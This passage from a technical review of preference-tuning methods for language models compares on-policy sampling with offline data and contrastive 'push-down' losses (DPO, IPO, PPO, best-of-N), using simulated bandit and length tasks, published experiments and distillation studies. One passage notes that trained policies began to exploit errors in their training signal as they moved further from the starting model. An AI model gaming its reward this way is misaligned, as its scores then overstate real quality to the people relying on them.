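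With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the objective for a single prompt. A group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10 gets the same weights as one with 0, 0, 0 and 1, about $-0.58$ for each zero and $+1.73$ for the winner, so the update doesn't depend on how much better the winner was. Although only GRPO explicitly pushes failures down, a gap between GRPO and REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards could therefore come from prompt weighting, clipping on stale samples or different noise.

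## Simulated tasks that vary where the reward peaks

The theory so far does not settle how push-down affects a whole training run. This is hard to determine from human preference data, because nobody knows the true reward or how often the starting model already produces high-reward responses. Tajwar and colleagues therefore built small tasks in which they could control how far the reward's peak lies from what the reference policy usually produces, and how much the preference data overlap with that policy.

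### The bandit

A bandit is a task in which the learner makes one choice and gets one reward. In this one, the prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, the response is ten tokens from the same vocabulary, and the policy is a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. For the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) and sorted them into 100 bins, one per token. The centre of the curve falls at token 15. Two reward functions score each token $a$:

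$$R_1(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\Big), \qquad R_2(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\Big).$$

A response's reward is the average of the rewards for its ten tokens. $R_2$ peaks at token 20, close to the centre of the reference policy, and $R_1$ peaks at token 70, far in its tail. By the Cauchy formula, token 20 starts out about eight times as likely as token 70. Because the ten tokens are independent, the perfect response for $R_2$ starts out roughly a billion times as likely as the perfect response for $R_1$.

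The perfect response for $R_1$ has a starting probability below one in $10^{24}$, so no learner will draw it from the reference policy. Training can still make progress because averaging gives partial credit: a response with one token near 70 scores better than a response with none. The learners also saw the true reward, so the bandit tests the effect of the peak's location without errors from a reward model.

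### Fresh and stale samples

These experiments vary how on-policy the data is. The policy generates a batch of $B$ responses, and the algorithm splits the batch into minibatches of fixed size $M$ and takes one gradient step on each. With $M=64$ and $B=64$, every step uses responses from the current policy. With $B=256$, the fourth step uses responses that are three updates old. A larger batch therefore makes the data more off-policy, even though each response is used only once.

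The other control is $T$, the number of gradient steps on the same data before the policy generates more. Raising $T$ increases both the staleness and the reuse of the data, so comparing the two controls helps separate the harm of staleness from the benefit of reuse.

With the total amount of data fixed, on-policy best-of-N learned faster and reached a higher reward when it sampled small batches often. This held for both reward functions, but stale data did much less harm on $R_2$. Best-of-N has no push-down term, so such a term can't explain the benefit of fresh data in these runs. Mode-seeking still could, since repeated rounds of positive-only training also concentrate probability on high-reward responses.

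Reusing each batch had a less consistent effect. For on-policy reward-weighted regression, taking more steps per batch ($T$) generally slowed learning, but five steps worked better than two, and ten worked better than seven. Tajwar and colleagues do not explain this pattern.

### Adding push-down to fixed data

The next experiment used a fixed dataset to isolate the effect of the loss. The reference policy wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the experiment compared four ways of training on them: best-of-N, reward-weighted regression, IPO, and a version of best-of-N that also lowered the probability of the nine responses it did not select.

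IPO and best-of-N with push-down learned clearly better policies than the two positive-only methods. The comparison between the two versions of best-of-N is the most useful because they share the same data, winner and positive term. Adding push-down brought best-of-N close to IPO on both rewards. On $R_2$, reward-weighted regression, the better of the positive-only methods, also came closer to IPO. In a simpler bandit with one-token responses, ordinary best-of-N beat IPO on $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that positive-only training works well enough when there are so few possible responses.

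With its usual setting, reward-weighted regression is nearly as selective as best-of-N, the other positive-only method. It weights each of the ten responses by $\exp(\bar R/\beta)$, where $\bar R$ is the normalised reward and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. A response whose reward is one standard deviation higher than another's therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The push-down version minimises

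$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x),$$

usually with $\beta=1$ (here the strength of the push-down, not of a KL penalty). Tajwar and colleagues compare the added term to unlikelihood training, but it descends $\log p$ instead. They found that the loss could run off towards minus infinity, so they stopped lowering a response once its probability fell below a threshold. The success of this method is therefore a success for push-down with a stopping rule.

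One response gets a weight of $+1$ and nine get $-1$, for a total of $-8$. If the logits at the first position could move freely, the logit of a token that none of the ten responses used would rise by $8\eta p_i$. So besides penalizing particular responses, the term moves the policy away from its starting distribution in general, which is useful on $R_1$ because nearly everything the reference policy produces there is poor. The bandit comparison has no control run that pushes down responses at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from this general effect. In Welleck and colleagues' experiment on repetition, random penalties gave about half the benefit of targeted ones.

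### Three length tasks

The next experiments used language models and rewards based on response length. The researchers trained the policy on preference pairs or on a reward model learned from them, and tracked the true reward, which they could compute exactly.

- Min Length rewards short responses, with an optimum of zero.
- Mode Length rewards responses close to a length of 203, the average in the dataset.
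- Skew Length has the same reward as Min Length but different preference data. With 95% probability, the researchers cut a response to a short length drawn from an exponential distribution. They left the other 5% as the supervised model wrote them.

In Min Length, PPO produced shorter responses when its samples were fresher, and batches of 64 and 128 raised the learned reward faster than batches of 192 and 256. Skew Length showed the same pattern with larger gaps. In Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference. REINFORCE and on-policy reward-weighted regression followed the same pattern, apart from some instability in the runs with the freshest samples.

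PPO also worked well with reused samples in Min Length, where eight steps per batch did about as well as one, but eight steps became unstable in Skew Length. Best-of-N improved with two steps per batch but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping. Best-of-N has no clipping, and raising the likelihood of old samples pulls the policy back towards the older version that generated them. This problem with positive-only training on stale data is separate from its lack of information about bad responses.

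On fixed data, DPO produced far shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length than supervised training on the chosen responses did. Offline reward-weighted regression also did worse than DPO. In Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally.

DPO does better here partly because supervised training only aims to imitate the chosen responses. If the reference policy's response lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 300, the shorter of two responses averages about 167. A model that perfectly imitates the chosen responses therefore also averages about 167, however long it trains. The optimal length is zero, so a method can reach it only by producing responses shorter than any in its training data.

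Contrastive training can do this when responses share features. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Each response's logit is a weighted sum of its features, and all three start with probability 1/3. Suppose the first is the best, but the data contain only pairs in which the second beats the third. Widening that margin moves the weights in the direction $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which raises the first response's logit, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. After a step of size 2, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best response's probability has doubled even though it never appears in the data, while the chosen and rejected responses have both become less likely.

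Length is an especially easy feature to extrapolate in Min Length, because the shorter response is preferred in every pair and the optimum is zero, which a policy can't overshoot. If the ideal length were 50, training that kept shortening responses past that point would lower the reward.

### Joining fresh samples to a contrastive loss

Tajwar and colleagues then combined on-policy sampling with a negative gradient by running DPO and IPO on pairs of the current policy's own responses, ranked by reward. The table gives final results for the tasks whose reward peaks far from the reference policy. Higher is better in the bandit and lower is better in the length tasks. The numbers in brackets show the spread across runs.

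| Method | Bandit, $R_1$ reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy reward-weighted regression | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The combination was best or tied for best on every task, which supports the claim that fresh samples and push-down are complementary. Which one matters more depends on the task. In the bandit, fresh samples without push-down beat push-down without fresh samples. In Min Length, push-down without fresh samples won by a wide margin. Offline DPO reached the same length there as on-policy DPO, but took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. In Skew Length, the runs vary too much to rank the first three methods.

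The shape of the reward may explain the reversal. Min Length rewards going as far as possible in one direction, so the learner only needs to know which direction to move, and fixed pairs can teach that. $R_1$ peaks at token 70 and is lower on both sides, so the learner also has to find where to stop, and samples from near the peak would help. No length task has a target that is both far from the reference policy and short of the end of the scale, so this explanation remains untested in the language models.

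PPO did poorly against on-policy DPO even though both methods have push-down and fresh samples, which is a different problem for the loss-based account. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal from the same batch, but they caution that on-policy DPO may not always win. The experimental settings may also explain the gap. PPO used one response per prompt, while on-policy DPO needs at least two and compares them directly. PPO also had an adaptive KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving as far from the reference policy as a zero-length response requires. The difference between these two rows is therefore weak evidence about the effect of push-down.

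The final results also have no row for offline supervised training. The learning curves show that this training did worse than offline DPO where the peak was far away, but without its final scores we can't calculate whether push-down added more on fresh data than on fixed data.

### The conditions in one table

The length tasks cover three of the four combinations of reward location and data coverage.

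| | Preference data overlap the reference policy | Preference data do not overlap it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward peaks near the reference policy** | Mode Length: all methods similar, freshness matters little | Not tested |
| **Reward peaks far from it** | Min Length: fresh samples help PPO, and DPO beats supervised training | Skew Length: fresh samples help PPO more, and on-policy DPO does best |

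The bandit experiment varied only the location of the reward peak, because its learners needed no reward model. Its results agree with the left-hand column, except that push-down still helped somewhat on $R_2$.

The empty cell is important because it describes a model that already writes good responses and then trains on pairs from other sources, as happens whenever somebody applies an old preference dataset to a strong new model. Song and colleagues give a reason to worry about offline DPO in this case. They prove that DPO and IPO can only guarantee a good result if the reference policy, which also supplies the data in their analysis, gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. Online reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs this only for responses from policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

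The difference arises because DPO applies its KL penalty only to responses in the dataset, while an online method applies it to the responses the policy generates. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy produces only two of them. DPO learns the implicit rewards of those two almost perfectly but sets each one 0.01 too low. With $\beta=0.1$, each of the two then has about 90% of its correct probability, and the remaining 10% of the total probability can go to the third response.

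To fix this, Song and colleagues kept DPO's offline pairs and added a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. Fresh samples helped even though nobody scored them. This suggests that offline push-down could make a good model drift where nothing in the data would correct it, although the experiment did not test the empty cell.

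Skew Length's data differ from the reference policy's responses but include many short ones, so they cover the region where the reward is highest. A dataset that covers neither the reference policy's responses nor this region would be a harder test of both the reward model and DPO.

### Limits of the simulations

These experiments give good evidence that the location of the reward peak matters, because they vary it while keeping much else the same. They are weaker evidence of how much it matters in practice. The bandit gives partial credit for every token, whereas a mathematics problem may score zero until the whole answer is right. The length rewards depend only on response length, which any model can change easily, and a reward model can learn that shorter is better from a few examples. Helpfulness can't be reduced to a single quantity like this. Lowering the probability of a long response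 teaches the model something about all long responses, but lowering the probability of an unhelpful one may teach it little about the many other ways to be unhelpful.

The models were also small, and Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the quality of the reward model. Each condition has only two settings (near or far, overlapping or not), so the results do not show at what point fresh samples or push-down start to help. As the calculations on Theorem 6.5 showed, the speed of a reverse-KL step does not explain why the benefits are largest when good responses are rare. The pattern itself has more support than any explanation of it, because the same researchers found similar benefits on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, two more realistic preference datasets. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to rewards based on length.

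### Estimating whether good responses are rare

On a real task nobody can plot the reward against the reference policy, but sampling gives a rough answer. If responses either succeed or fail, one can draw $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy before training, count the successes $c$, and estimate the success rate as $s=c/n$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ new samples is

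$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

For small $n$, a better estimate of that chance is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}\big/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ responses from the $n$ drawn that contain at least one success.

Whether a success counts as rare depends on the sampling budget. At a success rate of 1%, four samples contain at least one success 4% of the time, and 256 samples do 92% of the time. Finding no successes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. After 64 failures in a row, a true rate of up to about 4.6% is compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

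Success rates have to be kept separate for each prompt. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%, and eight samples per problem will solve only one of the two. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same average, but at least one of eight samples will solve a given problem 99.6% of the time. Fresh samples give the second model plenty to learn from on every prompt but give the first model nothing new.

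Kim and colleagues measure how poorly a sampling policy covers a target policy by a number $C$, which is at most the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the sampling policy's. If the target keeps only the successes, in their original proportions, that ratio is $1/s$, where $s$ is the success rate, so a success rate of 1% gives a ratio of 100. In their model, on-policy DPO converges quickly only if the batch is at least as large as a worst-case version of $C$, up to other factors. This suggests that small, frequent batches, which worked best in the bandit, would stop working on a task where most batches contain no success.

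Open-ended tasks have no clear line between success and failure. One option is to set a target score, such as the average reward of the chosen responses in the dataset, and count how often the reference policy reaches it. Another is to plot the best reward among $N$ samples as $N$ grows. If the curve flattens early, this suggests that the reference policy already produces responses close to its best, though better ones may exist that it almost never writes. Continued growth suggests either that better responses lie in the tail of its distribution or that some samples score highly because of errors in the reward model, so people should read some of the highest-scoring responses.

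The overlap between the preference data and the reference policy is easier to measure. Tajwar and colleagues define it through the average probability of the dataset's responses under the reference policy. In practice, one can compare the average log-likelihood per token of those responses with that of the reference policy's own samples for the same prompts. A large gap puts the task in the right-hand column of the table. If success rates are also high, the task falls in the untested cell, and a small trial comparing offline and on-policy DPO would be a safer guide than any of these simulations.

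## Preference experiments that separate sampling from the loss

Two kinds of experiment can separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the loss on real preference data. One keeps the loss and changes where the responses come from. The other keeps the responses and adds or removes the push-down term. Let $V$ be a model's final score, with one subscript for the source of its training responses (off-policy or on-policy) and one for its loss (positive-only or push-down). The interaction between sampling and loss is

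$$I=(V_{\text{on,push}}-V_{\text{on,pos}})-(V_{\text{off,push}}-V_{\text{off,pos}}).$$

If $I$ is positive, push-down helps more on fresh samples than on fixed ones. Rearranging the terms gives

$$I=(V_{\text{on,push}}-V_{\text{off,push}})-(V_{\text{on,pos}}-V_{\text{off,pos}}),$$

so a positive $I$ also means that fresh samples help more when the loss has a push-down term. In its purest form, the claim that push-down explains the online advantage predicts that the last bracket is zero: without a push-down term, fresh samples should bring no gain.

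### Adding push-down to fixed pairs

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with supervised training on the chosen responses, using two preference datasets. The first came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that tests preference methods with simulated human judgements. The reference policy, Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses to each prompt. The benchmark's model of human preferences chose the better one and also served as the gold reward. The second dataset, UltraFeedback, is about ten times larger and contains responses from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For this dataset, training started from a Mistral-7B model already trained to imitate GPT-3.5 conversations, and the gold reward came from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

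DPO raised the gold reward much more than supervised training did on both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The reference policy wrote the rejected responses in AlpacaFarm, while other models wrote those in UltraFeedback, so DPO's advantage did not depend on one source of text. This is good evidence that the loss matters when the responses stay fixed.

It is weaker evidence that the push-down term alone accounts for the difference, because DPO's target can also be far more concentrated than that of supervised training. A positive-only method with a more selective target would be a fairer comparison. However, Tajwar and colleagues point out that supervised methods that weighted responses by their feedback, or conditioned on it, did not outperform ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the original AlpacaFarm leaderboard.

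They also mention an exception, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), which found that contrastive and supervised training performed similarly when the same AI model wrote the responses and its preferences matched what it usually wrote. This fits the results of the simulated tasks, where push-down helped little when good responses were already common.

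### Fresher samples with the loss unchanged

On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues also varied how fresh the samples were by changing the batch size, as in their simulations. Fresher samples raised the gold reward for both REINFORCE and on-policy reward-weighted regression. Reward-weighted regression has no push-down term, so fresh samples can help without one. But even the runs with the stalest samples kept renewing their data, so this experiment covers only part of the range between on-policy sampling and a fixed dataset.

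Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced OAIF, a fully on-policy method, in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each training iteration, OAIF draws two responses from the current model and has a language model choose the better one. The resulting pair can be used in the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). The gradient passes through the likelihoods of the two responses but not through the sampling step, so the update formula is the same as in offline training.

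Kim and colleagues list OAIF among several on-policy methods that significantly outperformed offline training on human feedback. All three of OAIF's losses already lower the probability of the rejected response when used offline, so the mere presence of a negative gradient cannot explain the improvement. The labels may explain some of it, because the language model that chooses between responses adds judgements that an existing set of human comparisons doesn't contain.

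### Matching the distance from the starting model

Tang and colleagues designed their experiments so that the online method had no extra judgements to learn from. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, used it to relabel each dataset, and kept it as the gold judge throughout. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from those same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. The main experiments used 770-million-parameter policies, all trained with IPO.

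The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, where people vote between answers from two chatbots. The gold judge scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed opponent. That opponent was trained online with the gold judge's labels, so its training used better information than that of any policy compared.

Tang and colleagues treated the KL divergence from the starting model as a budget and plotted win rate against it at many checkpoints. For every method, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence.

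The tuning probably favoured the offline runs, so careless offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Offline runs used three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths, and the comparison pooled their results. Online runs used one fixed configuration, which earlier work had tuned extensively on summarisation but not on the other datasets.

### The same pairs in a different order

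That comparison used the same loss on different responses. Tang and colleagues next saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each. Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because each update receives the same input. They confirmed this, with training statistics agreeing to within about 0.1% for most of the run.

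They then trained on the online run's pairs in shuffled order. The responses, labels and loss were the same, but each pair no longer came from the policy being updated. An update might use responses from a much earlier or much later policy.

With IPO, shuffling removed most of the online advantage, leaving results little better than with ordinary offline data, except on Chat Arena, where they came much closer to online performance. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples didn't have to be perfectly fresh, but heavier shuffling lowered performance.

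Push-down alone cannot explain this result, because both runs pushed down the same responses. An interaction between push-down and sampling could explain it, since fresh sampling limits how often IPO pushes down unlikely tokens and shuffling removes that limit. Tang and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and shuffling also changes when the chosen responses appear in training.

Order may also matter less for larger models than the results from the 770-million-parameter models suggest. When the experiment was repeated with policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and shuffled training shrank considerably on two of three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

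### Better responses and wider margins

To test whether the offline responses were too poor, Tang and colleagues generated both responses to each prompt with the final online policy and used the gold judge to choose between them. Offline IPO on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate stayed far below that of the policy that had generated the data.

This result is stronger evidence about IPO than about offline training in general. A contrastive loss trains the model on the difference between two responses, and two good responses may not differ in a useful way. Supervised training on the same responses would presumably have transferred much of the stronger policy's ability, but this test included only IPO.

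Pairing responses from the online policy after 800 steps with responses from the same policy after 4,000 increased the contrast but didn't help either. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the 800-step policy worked better. The original dataset worked about as well, and the starting model had learned to imitate both responses in that dataset's pairs. The more useful datasets therefore contained text close to what the starting model would write, which made early offline training roughly on-policy.

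Push-down might also improve performance by widening the margin between chosen and rejected responses. Tajwar and colleagues' Lemma 6.2 gives conditions under which push-down widens this margin faster, and offline IPO did learn to separate the original pairs. When the policies' implicit rewards were used to classify those pairs, offline policies agreed with the gold judge on 60% to 70% of them, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate.

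Part of the reason is that an online policy's training data changes as it learns. Once the policy learns to separate preferred from rejected responses in one batch, it generates different responses, and the next batch comes from those. Its generations can improve while it gets worse at ranking the old pairs, so a wider margin on a fixed dataset is poor evidence that a model will generate better text.

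### Taking the push-down term out

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the loss-based explanation. They replaced IPO with best-of-2, which is supervised training on the preferred response from each pair, and trained with it both offline and online.

Neither run had a push-down term, but online best-of-2, which trains on fresh samples, still outperformed offline best-of-2 on two of the three datasets discussed for this test. The last bracket in the formula for $I$ was therefore positive on those datasets, whereas the pure push-down explanation predicts zero.

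Chat Arena was the exception, with offline best-of-2 doing about as well as the online version, and slightly better at large divergences from the starting model. Tang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on the winners may be enough for this dataset. The winning answers came from a variety of chatbots, many of them probably better than a 770-million-parameter policy, so the policy may have gained more from imitating them than from training further on its own answers. This is speculation, but it would also explain why changing the loss mattered so much on this dataset.

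Under best-of-2, the shuffled online data roughly matched the online curve, whereas under IPO they had mostly fallen well below it. Best-of-2 learns only from positive responses and could use the saved ones in any order, but IPO, which is contrastive, needed most of them to be recent.

As a simplified case, suppose responses are either good or bad, and a model starts with 10% good ones. If it fits the winners from each round perfectly, its share of good responses rises from $s$ to $1-(1-s)^2$ each round.

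| Round of best-of-2 | Share of good responses among the winners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 97% |

Offline training on the first set of winners ends at 19%. Training on all five sets in random order ends at their average, about 58%, because supervised learning copies the mixture. This is well short of the online result. In this example, the learner trained on shuffled data follows the same curve of quality against KL divergence as the online learner but stops partway along it. Matching curves in Tang and colleagues' experiment therefore don't imply equal final performance.

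The best-of-2 test is evidence that the online advantage doesn't require push-down, though push-down may still contribute to it. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the gap under IPO to problems with contrastive losses on fixed data, which a supervised loss reduced on some datasets. If they are right, the push-down term widens the gap partly by making offline training worse, whereas the loss-based explanation treats the term as a benefit.

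The test also does not rule out mode-seeking, because repeated rounds of best-of-2 concentrate probability on high-reward responses too. That concentration comes from the repeated sampling, so the mode-seeking and fresh-sample explanations make the same prediction here.

### The coverage account

Kim and colleagues attribute the online advantage to coverage, which improves with each on-policy round, and give push-down no special role. In their simplified setting, any learner whose pairs all come from the initial policy needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, whatever loss it uses, where $C$ measures how poor the initial coverage can be. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. For $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring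 constants and other factors, this gives a million pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy. On-policy DPO also outperformed off-policy DPO in their language-model experiments. However, the theory assumes new labels from the true preferences, which Tang and colleagues' online runs lacked. It also gives no obvious reason why shuffling a saved set of well-covered responses should reduce its value, which fits the best-of-2 results but not most of the IPO results.

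### Push-down on fresh samples

None of these experiments directly measures $V_{\text{on,push}}-V_{\text{on,pos}}$, the effect of push-down once the samples are fresh. Tang and colleagues trained with both IPO and best-of-2 online, but they used the results to compare sampling within each loss, not to compare the losses.

The AlpacaFarm leaderboard gives some indirect evidence in favour of push-down. Tajwar and colleagues report that methods such as ReST and Quark, which train on the model's own samples without a negative gradient, outperformed supervised fine-tuning but not on-policy reinforcement learning. PPO and offline DPO were the two best methods. The leaderboard compares complete training systems, so the missing negative gradient is only one of many possible reasons for the lower scores of methods without one.

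Contrastive training is not always the better choice for fresh samples. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained on fresh responses with weighted supervised learning, which has no push-down term as long as the weights are not negative. Their method, DAR, outperformed both OAIF and online RLHF baselines in GPT-4-Turbo evaluations and on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

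But DAR and OAIF also use different feedback. OAIF asks the AI judge which of two responses is better, while DAR asks it to score each response. He and colleagues found that these scores agreed with human judgements more often than the AI's pairwise preferences did. A score also indicates how good a response is, rather than only which of the two is better. DAR's better feedback could have made up for a worse loss, so the result doesn't show which loss is better when both use the same labels.

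### The results side by side

The table stacks the two-by-two comparison for each experiment. It gives directions instead of scores because the experiments used different gold rewards and opponents. A dash marks a combination the comparison does not cover.

| Experiment | Responses | Positive-only | With a push-down term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Offline | Supervised training: smaller gain | DPO: larger gain |
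| | On-policy | Reward-weighted regression: better with fresher samples | REINFORCE: better with fresher samples; on-policy DPO: – |
| Tajwar and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Offline | Supervised training: smaller gain | DPO: larger gain |
| | On-policy | – | – |
| Tang and colleagues | Offline | Best-of-2: behind online, except on Chat Arena | IPO: behind online |
| | On-policy | Best-of-2: ahead of offline, except on Chat Arena | IPO: ahead of offline |
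| Guo and colleagues, OAIF | Offline | – | Human feedback: worse |
| | On-policy | – | AI feedback: better |
| Kim and colleagues | Offline | – | DPO: worse |
| | On-policy | – | DPO: better |
| He and colleagues | Offline | – | – |
| | On-policy | DAR with AI scores: better | OAIF with AI preferences: worse |

Reading down a column gives the effect of sampling, and here the evidence is fairly consistent: fresher responses usually helped under both kinds of loss. Reading across gives the effect of push-down. The offline rows favour it, while the on-policy rows contain only one direct contrast between the two kinds of loss, and that contrast changes the feedback too. (A four-way comparison does exist in research on forgetting, with a different outcome from preference reward.)

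### What else differed between the runs

Learning rates need separate tuning for each loss. At the first step of DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the gradient that raises the chosen response is one-twentieth as large as in supervised training, because it is scaled by $\beta$ times the pair's weight of one half. The Adam optimiser cancels much of a constant difference in scale, but DPO's pair weights also change during training, so the same learning rate can move the model by different amounts under each loss.

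Tajwar and colleagues list five learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for DPO, or 20 combinations, but only four learning rates for supervised training, the highest of which is half the highest for DPO. The larger search is more likely to find a run that scores well by chance. If all settings were equally good and scores varied only by normally distributed noise, the best of 20 runs would on average beat the best of four by about 0.8 standard deviations. This advantage probably doesn't explain DPO's much larger gains, but an equal search would make the comparison fairer.

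Distance from the reference policy is harder to treat as a simple confounder. The comparisons of DPO and supervised training on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback measured the overall gain in reward, not the gain at equal KL divergence. In the bandit, adding push-down also moved the policy further from its starting point. The distance is a confounder if supervised training could have moved as far with a higher learning rate, but it is part of the contrastive loss's effect if supervised training couldn't because it had already matched its target.

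Tang and colleagues matched the KL divergence, which solves only part of this problem. Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy after moving in very different directions, and one may have moved toward responses that no one wanted. Equal divergence also doesn't mean equal computation, because online training has to generate responses and run a preference model. Tang and colleagues deliberately left that computation out of the comparison.

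Response length could inflate the apparent benefit of either on-policy sampling or negative gradients. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels usually favour much longer responses, and use this to argue that the reward's peak lies away from the reference policy. This preference for length also means a method could raise its reward largely by producing longer responses. Their real-data comparisons use average gold reward, which doesn't separate extra length from better content. Tang and colleagues trained with a target length of 128 tokens, which probably limited this effect without removing it. Comparing responses of similar length would show how much of each gain remains.

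Supervised training imitates the chosen responses, so better ones directly produce a better model. A contrastive loss depends more on how the chosen response differs from the rejected one, which is why IPO could learn so little from pairs of strong responses. Replacing an old dataset with a better one could therefore reverse the ranking of the two losses without any change in sampling.

On-policy training also makes losses harder to compare, because two losses cannot keep training on identical fresh responses. After the first update the policies differ, so they generate different responses, and the better policy has better winning responses to learn from. Training one policy on the other's saved responses would keep the text identical, but those responses would be off-policy for the policy that didn't generate them. Researchers can match the prompts, the number of samples and the labelling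 model, but the results will still include the effect of training on different responses.

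## Crossed experiments in distillation and forgetting

The preference experiments contain almost no direct comparison of losses with and without push-down on fresh samples. Experiments in two neighbouring fields, distillation and catastrophic forgetting, come closer. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of old abilities as it learns a new task. Neither field measures preference reward, so the relevance of each experiment to on-policy gains depends on what it measured instead.

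### Distillation: sampling crossed with the KL direction

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, varied the source of the training text and the shape of the loss separately. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[D(y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{student}}\big[D(y)\big],$$

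where $D(y)$ compares the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities at each position of $y$ and averages over the positions. They set $\lambda$ to 0 (fixed text only), 0.5 or 1 (the student's own text only). For $D$ they used the forward KL, the reverse KL and three settings of the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which interpolates between the two.

The teacher supplies exact target probabilities for each token, which the earlier one-step comparison of the two KL directions had to assume. But this design does not vary push-down, because a step on either KL lowers the logits of tokens to which the student gives sufficiently more probability than the teacher does.

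The experiments used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. The teacher had 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million.

| Outcome | Effect of the student's own text | Effect of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, word overlap (ROUGE-2), greedy decoding | Better than fixed text | Small |
| The same, sampling at temperature 1 | Better than fixed text | Reverse KL and JSD near it best, forward KL poor |
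| English–German translation, BLEU | Better than fixed text | JSD better than either KL, less so for a larger student |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | Better than fixed text or a mixture | Forward KL good, reverse KL good too, especially on fixed text |
| Exam and reasoning questions after instruction tuning, accuracy | Better than ordinary distillation | Reverse KL much better than forward KL |

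Training on the student's own text therefore helped even when the divergence stayed the same, so the KL direction at each token can't explain the whole benefit. A capacity gap can't explain it either, because when teacher and student had the same size and architecture, training on the student's text still gave the best results on GSM8K, and the student outperformed its teacher.

A mode-seeking explanation is still possible at the level of whole responses. Apart from the division by length, the reverse KL between whole-response distributions is the sum of the token-level reverse KLs, averaged over the student's text. The forward KL is the sum of the token-level forward KLs, averaged over the teacher's text. Combining the token-level forward KL with the student's text gives a hybrid. It trains the student to cover all the teacher's likely next words, but only after openings that the student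 already writes, so it does not penalize the student for missing good responses that it never begins.

The on-policy runs also received more information, because the teacher scores every new response token by token, while a fixed dataset repeats the same texts. On summarisation, GKD with 5% of the training articles and no human summaries did better than ordinary distillation with all the articles. This doesn't address Swamy and colleagues' question, which was why fresh samples help when they bring no new judgements.

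The effect of the divergence on summaries depended heavily on decoding. Mode-seeking losses gave better summaries at temperature 1, but the gap narrowed as the temperature fell. Sampling at a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, much as a mode-seeking loss does, so lowering the temperature could give part of the same gain without any change in training. The instruction-tuning result is harder to attribute to decoding. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the main intent of an instruction, but they conclude that the best divergence depends on the task.

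### Four objectives on one forgetting task

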